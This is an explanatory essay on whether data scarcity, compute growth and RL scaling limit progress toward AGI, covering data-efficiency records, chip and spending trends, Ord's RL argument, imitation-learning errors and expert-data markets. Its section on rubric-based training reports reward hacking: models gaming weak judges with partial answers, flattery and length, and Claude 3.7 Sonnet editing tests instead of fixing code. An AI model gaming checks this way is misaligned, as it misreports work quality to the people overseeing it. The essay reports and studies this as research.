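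In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (*q0*, 2026) reached 2.987, which they count as a 12.9-fold saving. They save copies of a model during a long training run, rather than training every member of the group from scratch. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and save a copy each time the rate reaches a low point. Raising the rate pushes the model away from the solution it had reached, so the copies differ enough to be worth averaging. After the first few cycles, each new copy is also trained to match the probabilities its predecessor gave to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the text alone, such as which wrong words would have been nearly right. Finally, they do a short calculation on held-out text to set how much each copy counts.

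These savings take a great deal of computation. Q Labs says that an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors is equivalent to about 100 passes over the text with the basic model. The March record took about 88 machine-hours and the April record 272, or roughly 9,000 and 27,000 times the computation of a single pass. On the conversion that Mandal and colleagues use, the April record raised the saving only from 10 to about 12. Their own method needs less computation, and matched a strong group of separately trained models with less than a quarter as many passes. It also has diminishing returns, since going from 256 passes to 960 raised the saving only from 12 to 12.9.

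The same approach can save more on other kinds of data. In the Q Labs report *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (November 2026), Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues applied one recipe to molecules, DNA and crystal structures, and found savings of up to 56-fold for molecules and 24-fold for the other two. After further training on specific tasks, their molecular model did better on all eight parts of a standard test of predicting molecular properties than a model trained on about 350 times as much data. This is good evidence that the gains can carry over to useful skills, though in a much narrower domain than language.

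### Synthetic text

Developers can also get more out of a fixed dataset by having a model rewrite it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training on several rephrasings of each document lowered the loss on ordinary web text. A rephrasing contains few new facts, but it puts the same facts in different words, so a model trained on several versions is less likely to memorise any one of them.

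Whether this counts as saving data depends on which model generates the text. If that model was trained on trillions of tokens, some of what the student learns comes from those trillions. Kim and colleagues avoided this by generating text with a 300-million-weight model trained only on the 200 million tokens. They then trained a new model of the same size on the generated text together with the original. The new model did better than its teacher and roughly matched the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Earlier studies had found that models get worse when they train on their own output, and Kim and colleagues attribute their success to keeping the original text in the mixture.

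Low token counts can also leave out work done to prepare the data. The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text* describes a model with a billion weights that the startup Sapient Intelligence trained on only 40 billion tokens. All of them were instructions paired with responses, so much of the work of turning raw text into useful answers was done before training started.

### How much of the human gap this closes

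These savings can't be multiplied together, because they have different baselines and some include the same gains. The 8.5-fold saving from the Chinchilla law is relative to a model of the best size that reads its text once, while the 5.17-fold saving is relative to a standard recipe that already includes rereading and a choice of model size. The Slowrun figures combine gains from size, rereading and averaging, so 12.9-fold is the best single measure of what researchers have achieved so far on ordinary text.

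If that saving held at every scale, it would reduce the ratio of Llama 3.1's training text to a person's lifetime of words from 75,000 to about 6,000, and the ratio for Qwen 3 from 180,000 to about 14,000. A model trained on a person's 200 million tokens would do as well as an ordinary one trained on 2.6 billion, which is about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. The saving looks more important if sensory experience counts as data, since the original ratio is then only between 100 and 10,000.

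A 12.9-fold saving in data matters more to developers worried about running out of text. If their needs double every year, it would delay the shortage by almost four years, or somewhat less because Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some rereading. However, developers couldn't increase their computing power fast enough if the saving required anything like Slowrun's ratio of extra computing power to data saved. At fourfold growth a year, a 27,000-fold increase in computing power takes more than seven years.

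It is also uncertain whether the saving would hold at the scale of a frontier model. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3.1 used over 9,000 times as many. The curves that Kim and colleagues fitted for the different recipes have similar exponents and similar floors, which would make the saving constant at every scale, but they call this analysis preliminary. Such curves may be unreliable at larger scales, because two that fit small experiments well have very different floors. Kim and colleagues estimate that with unlimited text the loss would stop falling at about 1.9, at which a model typically gives the true next token a probability of 15%. The law that Xu and colleagues fitted to similar data levels off at 0.306, or 74%, which is hard to believe of ordinary web text.

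Lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean more skill. Mandal and colleagues found an average saving of 16-fold on three simple tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, so the gains aren't confined to predicting text. But their best system correctly answered only 49% of the questions on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing scores 25%. None of these experiments measured whether the models learned new tasks more quickly, the ability most relevant to AGI. In-context learning seems to need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of ordinary training. A 12.9-fold saving would bring only the low end of that range within a person's 200 million, if it applied to in-context learning at all.

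Patel doubts that the leading developers have made much progress on data efficiency in recent years, and thinks they have mostly collected more and better data. Patel's evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy hidden training tricks that way, so the lag should be longer if the tricks mattered most. The short lag is suggestive, but tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change employers.

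Investors are now paying for more radical attempts. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that its founders are considering replacements for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The article also describes Core Automation, which former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek started to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. A hundredfold saving would be about eight times the Slowrun record, but would still leave Llama 3.1 needing 750 times as many words as a person.

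## How far computing power can still grow

Nearly every known way to make up for scarce data uses more computing power. If Bouchard is right that growth in computing power cannot physically continue, the other obstacles become harder to overcome too. One can estimate the limit by listing what a larger training run requires (chips, electricity, buildings and money), finding how fast the supply of each is growing, and seeing which falls behind first. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the main growth rates.

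| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | 5× | 625× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 150× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 39× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 4.9× |

The growth rates of spending and computing power are consistent with each other. If developers spend 3.5 times as much on chips each year, and chips provide 1.49 times as much computing power for the same money, training runs grow 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with the same improvement in chips, that gives 2.5-fold annual growth (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth rate of chip capacity.

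The growth rates in the first and third rows can't both continue for long. At those rates, the largest training run would grow 625-fold in four years and the supply of new chips 39-fold, so the run would need 16 times its present share of the chips.

### How training outgrew the supply of chips

The computing power used for training has grown faster than chip supply partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Training runs have also become longer, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027, because a run that lasts too long finishes with outdated chips and methods.

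Developers can also use more of their own chips for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research, so a developer that moves chips from this work to the final run may find fewer improvements for the next run.

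Training runs still have room to grow. By a rough calculation, the largest run of known size used about 1% of the computing that the world's AI chips could do in a hundred days. Epoch AI estimates that this run, for xAI's Grok 4, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the end of 2025 the world was running AI chips equivalent to perhaps 16 million of Nvidia's H100s, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Working for a hundred days at 40% of that speed, they could do about 5.5 × 10²⁸ operations.

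If the computing power used for the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply doubles every year. Starting from Grok 4's share, it would need every AI chip in the world after about seven years. A single company would reach its practical limit sooner. OpenAI had roughly a tenth of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and a run on this path would need a tenth of the world's chips by about 2029. OpenAI would then have to stop serving customers for a hundred days to train one model.

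A developer can postpone this for only a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they keep quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's triples, a combined share of 20% would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the world's total.

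### Money, factories and power

Money will probably run short first. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to pay for further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. Once the leading developers can't increase their share of the chips, quadrupling computing power each year would mean spending 2.7 times as much each year, even if chips keep improving at the current rate. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of present world output. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow like this only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

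Construction mostly delays growth in computing power. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors then wait longer to see whether the last expansion paid off before they fund the next. This would push a trillion-dollar cluster back from about 2030 to 2035.

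That forecast already looks somewhat pessimistic. It started from growth of 2.2 times a year in OpenAI's computing stock, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would triple its spending on computing in 2026, to $50 billion. The analysis also dated Meta's Hyperion site to late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest site today.

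The need for electricity has not stopped the expansion either. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, and OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Recent figures for chips are mixed. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped per quarter doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

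### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Even if the supply of computing power keeps growing, models may not become much more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that the gains from RL, the stage of training behind most recent progress, grow too slowly with computing power for developers to scale RL much further. He compares RL with inference, the computation a model does when it answers a question.

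1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, giving a reasoning model 100 times more inference typically raises its score from about 20% to 80%.
2. In the charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, the line for RL is half as steep. A hundred times more RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. The chart for the next model, o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
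3. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training. Earlier estimates suggest that inference would have to grow 1,000-fold to have the same effect. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would have to grow a million-fold.
4. Early increases were cheap because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much computing power as pre-training, ten times more RL adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggested they were for Grok 4, ten times more RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times more expensive.
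5. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 chips in one data centre. A million times more computing power would mean about a million such data centres and five years of the world's electricity.

Ord concluded that developers might get one more jump from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

### Why a pass or fail teaches so little

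Ord linked this poor scaling to how little information RL provides. According to a companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), picking the true next token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. But a well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so it gains only about 3 bits per token from pre-training.

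In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields no more than 0.0001 bits a token, and an attempt of a million tokens, a plausible length for long programming tasks, no more than 0.000001. Compared with pre-training's 3 bits, that is 30,000 to 3 million times less.

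The essay warns against reading too much into this ratio. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment contains a lot of useless information, whereas knowing whether a program worked is nearly always useful. Partial marks can also give a model more information than a pass or fail.

A fixed disadvantage also can't explain why Ord's line for RL is less steep. If RL always provided a ten-thousandth as much information, reaching any given score would take 10,000 times more computing power, but a hundredfold increase would still bring the same improvement as it would without the disadvantage.

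The line gets flatter only if the information per unit of computing power falls as training goes on. This happens when attempts get longer. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, went from about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem to 23,000 in its next version. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more computing power allows only ten times as many attempts. If RL otherwise scaled as well as pre-training, a GPT-sized step would then require 10,000 times more computing power for RL, rather than a million times more.

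### Problems with the million-fold estimate

Ord's figure is sensitive because any error in the slopes changes the number of factors of ten. The evidence for the slopes is a handful of company charts, mostly for one mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis of the o1 charts. One of the studies behind the third step, by Jones in 2021, was about programs that play the board game Hex. Modest changes to the two assumptions have large effects:

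| Extra inference equal to a GPT-sized step | Factors of ten of RL per factor of ten of inference | Extra RL needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 2 | 1,000,000× |
| 1,000× | 1.5 | 32,000× |
| 100× | 2 | 10,000× |
| 100× | 1.5 | 1,000× |

Ord's straight lines may also be the wrong shape over long distances. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how RL improves with computing power, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

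R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of unseen problems the model solves after RL with an amount C of computing power. R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times more computing power. B was about 2 for Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, so a fourfold increase is enough. A 10,000-fold increase would correspond to a B of about 0.3. The comparison is loose because they tested their models on the same kind of problems they had trained on.

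The ceiling limits progress more than Ord's straight line does, because more RL barely improves performance near the top. But developers can raise the ceiling. In one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also overtook the main one with a sixth as much RL. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* therefore treats these laws as a guide to getting the most out of a given base model.

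Over a short range, a straight line is hard to tell from part of an S-curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the same two training runs, and the fits were often nearly identical. When they continued training to almost twice the computing power, one run stayed closer to the straight line and the other began to level off. Ord extends a straight line much further, by a factor of a million.

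Developers also have little reason to scale RL alone. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster as RL increased. In the law fitted to these results, the best share of computing power for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. The link with pre-training also appeared in a mathematics model with a billion weights, which is still tiny by frontier standards. If it holds for larger models, a million-fold increase in RL with no extra pre-training would be a very wasteful use of computing power.

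### Whether pre-training had stalled

Ord considered RL on its own because pre-training seemed to have stalled, which is the opening claim of Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). There were good reasons to believe this at the time. GPT-4.5, a very large model, had disappointed people, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT model being about a hundred times larger than the last.

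The stall now looks more like a delay at one company than a general limit. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, but has since fixed its problems with pre-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time and of computing power for experiments, so it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-4.5. Meta rebuilt its pre-training methods over nine months and says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) that it can now match its previous model's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

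None of this shows how large the pre-training runs of 2026 were. Developers rarely publish the figures, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold growth rate is less certain for the last two years.

Ord predicted that cheap RL scaling would soon end and said that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. A year later, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, was still rising by 14 points a year, as it had since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

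The index can't show where the gains came from, and they may have come from models reasoning for longer, as Ord expected. Ord had calculated that longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, showed on three tests. Ord's main worry about longer reasoning is its cost, but that is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, an answer that needs 100 times as much inference as an ordinary one would, in about two years, cost what an ordinary one costs today.

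### Slowing, stopping and falling short of AGI

There is strong evidence that growth in computing power will slow. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that training systems will become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. If spending then levels off, they will improve only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov puts at 1.4 times a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase will take until about 2050. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49 times a year, it would take until about 2047. One commenter expects chip factories to keep expanding and puts the later growth at 1.56 times a year, in which case it would still take until about 2045.

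A slowdown would affect research as well as model size, because developers would have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. Another commenter on Nesov's post guesses that if growth in computing power slows sharply by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, since developers take a while to make full use of the chips they have. Automated AI research could offset some of the loss.

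There is much less evidence that growth will stop. Even if companies never raised their spending again, each year's chips would be better than the last and would add to those already running. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029. Bouchard is right that the current rate of growth can't last, but slower growth could continue for many years.

Nobody has good evidence on whether AGI needs more computing power than the world can supply. Answering that requires an estimate of how much AGI needs, which falls whenever someone finds a more efficient method, as Meta's tenfold saving shows. Ord comes closest, but he calculates only the computing power needed for one GPT-sized step by one route, and nobody knows how many steps remain.

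The limit on computing power would matter most if AGI had to learn from little data and developers could achieve that only by using much more compute. The April Slowrun record relied on a 27,000-fold increase in compute. Scaling up a frontier training run by the same factor would take about 11 years at the growth rate of the chip supply, or about 26 years if spending levelled off.

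## When human examples of a skill run short

More computing power can't supply examples of a skill that nobody has recorded. It can sometimes let a model practise instead, but only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. The shortage of human examples is therefore much more serious for skills where attempts are hard to judge.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, divides data shortages into three types. In a shortage of quantity, a developer has suitable examples but needs more of them. In a shortage of quality, the examples show the right skill, but done too badly. In a shortage of coverage, the data doesn't show the skill at all, or shows only its results. For instance, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

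A developer can usually find out by experiment which of these is the problem. If a model trained on all the examples does much better than one trained on half of them, more examples of the same kind will probably help. If replacing average examples with the same number of expert ones helps, quality was the problem. If neither helps and the failures cluster in situations that the examples leave out, the examples cover too few situations, although a model that is too small can fail in a similar way. If the model already succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, it may not need more demonstrations, because trial and error can make the successes more common.

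Programming is unusually well recorded. The internet holds an enormous amount of finished code, much of it with tests. But even in this field, as Forethought points out, far less data shows good research taste, such as knowing which experiment to run next.

Recorded examples of psychotherapy are very scarce. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard explains that privacy keeps most sessions unrecorded, that transcripts lose important information, and that even psychology professors struggle to show their students real therapy. A model can be trained on therapy textbooks, but they rarely show how a good therapist would respond to a particular client. Trainee therapists learn largely by practising under supervision rather than from recordings. Records of private negotiations are similarly incomplete, because the contract may survive but the offers and bluffs that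 led to it usually don't.

### Why small errors grow

When a model learns by imitating an expert, one mistake can lead to others, and more recordings of good work don't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the model chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations the expert encountered. If it stayed in such situations, it would make εT mistakes on average over a task of T steps, but Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the number can grow as εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the first mistake can put the model in a situation the expert never encountered. The recordings don't show what to do there, so another mistake becomes more likely.

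With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, εT is 1 and εT² is 1,000, which would mean a mistake at every step. The bound is loose for a task this long, because a model that never recovers from its first mistake gets about 370 of the 1,000 steps wrong on average. In a task of 100 steps it gets about 5 wrong, so making the task ten times longer produces about 75 times as many mistakes.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

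1. Train the model on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the model attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the model on everything, and repeat.

The bound then becomes uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the example above gives one expected mistake instead of up to 1,000. But u is small only when mistakes are easy to correct. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, but a negotiator who reveals their lowest acceptable price can't take it back. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, which is hard to arrange when experts are scarce.

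The worse bound doesn't always apply to plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study models that, like language models, use the same weights at every step and learn by the −log p rule. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that some setting of the weights would reproduce the expert exactly. Under these conditions, their upper limit on the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a run depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. If that chance is 0.001, and a run that goes wrong contains at most 1,000 mistakes, the expected number of mistakes per run is at most 1. This is compatible with the older result, which allows the errors to be scattered so that most long runs contain at least one. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer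 tasks did not make imitation worse.

Human experts often break both assumptions. A therapist may answer the same remark differently on different days, and may be reacting to an expression that the transcript leaves out. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert for corrections. Imitation can therefore still work for long tasks, but it is least dependable for skills like the therapist's, which are also the hardest to record.

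### Practice instead of demonstrations

RL with verifiable rewards needs problems and a way to score the answers, but no demonstrations. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that one RL stage in the training of Qwen 3 used fewer than 4,000 pairs of questions and answers. It warns that this figure understates the resources RL needs, because each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and finding such questions takes a lot of computation. A later stage covered more than 20 subject areas, but Qwen's developers did not disclose how many examples it used.

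This training requires questions that the model can answer correctly at least some of the time. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

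If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 63% |

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a developer with enough computing power can find successes for it to learn from, but at one in a million, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward is hopeless for most purposes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with pass-or-fail rewards, where models never learned the desired behaviour if its initial probability was too low.

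Demonstrations are still useful here because they can raise p enough for RL to work, and this may take only a few. Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions, and then used RL. Three rounds of this raised the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher could already solve such problems. For a skill that no model has, people would have to write the solutions.

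### Whether RL adds abilities

Many researchers suspect that RL only sharpens a model, making it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, the gains will level off at a limit set by pre-training, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) explains, and RL can't make up for missing examples of a skill in the pre-training data.

The usual test compares the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, before and after RL. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little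 of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike RL, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

These models may not have had enough RL. ProRL, a method from Nvidia, trains for much longer and takes steps to keep the model exploring. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model solved. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version had a 96% success rate on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a few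 other kinds of puzzle, the first version still did better than its base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

The pattern also appears in tasks where a model must use tools over many steps. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues compared 14 open models before and after post-training on three sets of such tasks. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, post-training reduced the benefit of making up to 128 attempts. On a simulated shopping site, post-training raised the share of tasks that Google's Gemma 4 31B solved every time from zero to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%. These comparisons cover all of post-training, not RL alone, and the researchers switched off the trained models' extended reasoning for most of them.

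Several experiments seem to show new abilities, though some are weaker evidence than others. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better with two attempts after RL than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that RL added a new ability, since Yue and colleagues often saw the base model overtake the RL-trained one only after many more attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a modified form of RL solved three problems from a mathematics competition that neither the base model nor ordinary RL solved, but three problems are a very small sample.

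In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in training. A small Qwen model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary RL didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, until the model could occasionally solve a whole puzzle, and went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

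The model's 12,800 failures before training imply an average success rate below about 0.02%, though not necessarily zero. The ability was therefore new for practical purposes, but it was also narrow. In a separate set of programming tasks, the trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) explains much of the disagreement with an experiment that controlled all the training data. The researchers pre-trained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations then raised the share of harder problems that the models could solve within 128 attempts, by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were already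 familiar or much too hard. Most of the sceptical results come from mathematics and coding tests, which resemble the familiar problems.

RL could also carry a skill over to a new setting, such as the same arithmetic in a story about schools instead of zoos, but only if pre-training had included some simple examples from that setting. These examples were too few at 0.1% of the pre-training data but sufficient at 1%, which is still 100 million of the models' 10 billion training tokens. RL can therefore reduce the number of examples a skill needs and extend the skill beyond them, but it seldom works without any examples.

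### Tasks that no program can score

Developers increasingly have another model mark answers on writing, strategy or medical advice against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Dylan Patel and AJ note that OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and expect such rubrics to make RL workable in many fields. A rubric still requires expertise, but an expert can often recognise a good answer more quickly than write one, and developers can use the same rubric to mark any number of the model's attempts.

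But RL reinforces whatever the judge rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions. Training with weak judges raised the scores a great deal, but stronger judges did not confirm the improvement. For example, the models had learned to get full marks by satisfying half of a two-part criterion. Training with stronger judges reduced this exploitation but didn't end it, and a better judge couldn't correct for faults that the rubric didn't mention. Judges using the rubric preferred the model after RL, while judges without it preferred the original.

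Flattery, self-praise and length also raise an answer's score, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes varying the rubric during training, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template, and checking progress with a second judge not used in training. Models can also cheat when a program scores their answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code, though a developer can repair a test more easily than define good judgement.

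In psychotherapy, a judge could use a rubric to check whether a reply is respectful and follows an accepted method. But it may take months to see whether the client has improved, and even then nobody can be sure which of hundreds of replies helped. Training with rubrics can therefore probably make a model sound like a competent therapist sooner than it can make the model good at helping clients. Simulated clients would allow unlimited practice, but the model would learn what works on the simulation, which may not work with real clients.

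### The market for expert data

When developers can't get the data they need from the internet or a program, they buy it. Experts write example answers with explanations of their reasoning, questions that current models get wrong, and rubrics for grading answers. Engineers build practice environments, such as imitation websites or copies of office software, where a model can attempt a task repeatedly. Forethought describes how Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crowds of casual workers to formally qualified experts, and how the startup Mechanize builds environments out of real software. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury.

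Exact figures for the size of this market in 2026 are hard to find, but Dwarkesh Patel expects its annual revenue to grow soon from billions of dollars to tens of billions. Besides the specialists in Word files, data companies advertise for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings and consultants to write template market research. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng likewise describes progress as piecemeal. To make a model good at one programming language or one niche of finance, researchers may have to find or generate data for that niche and clean it. Teaching a model to use a web browser may take many practice environments, each for a narrow set of tasks.

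If the training data for a skill takes 300 experts 100 hours each to produce, at $100 an hour, it costs $3 million, and $3 billion a year would pay for a thousand such skills. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that developers can afford to cover the common tasks of most large professions. They can't do the same for a skill that only 20 people have, however much they spend. The total cost also depends on how much each dataset helps with related tasks, and Forethought judges that the benefits of RL still generalise only to a fairly limited extent.

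### Past the best human examples

Buying expert data also becomes less useful as models improve, because no human can demonstrate work above the level of the best experts. Forethought calls this level the "human-quality ceiling". Developers can raise data quality up to that level by filtering out bad examples and hiring better experts, but to go past it they have to create examples better than any that exist.

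Models can improve beyond the best human examples when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Self-play, for example, took AlphaStar far beyond the level it had reached by imitating human games. A model can also spend a long time on a problem, keep its best answer, and train on that answer until it can produce similar work quickly. Forethought expects progress to slow but not stop when models pass the level of the best human examples, because creating data is harder than collecting it. It also points out that data in many areas has already been approaching that level, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

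That argument is persuasive for mathematics and programming but much weaker for therapy or diplomacy. Judges in those fields may be unable to recognise work better than any they have seen, and a model that trains on the answers it rates highest may only reinforce its existing preferences. But AGI only has to match a well-educated adult, so a model can reach that level in most skills without surpassing the best human examples. The ceiling set by human examples is therefore more of a limit on systems beyond AGI. The harder cases for AGI are skills with too few examples to get a model started and no reliable way to score its practice.

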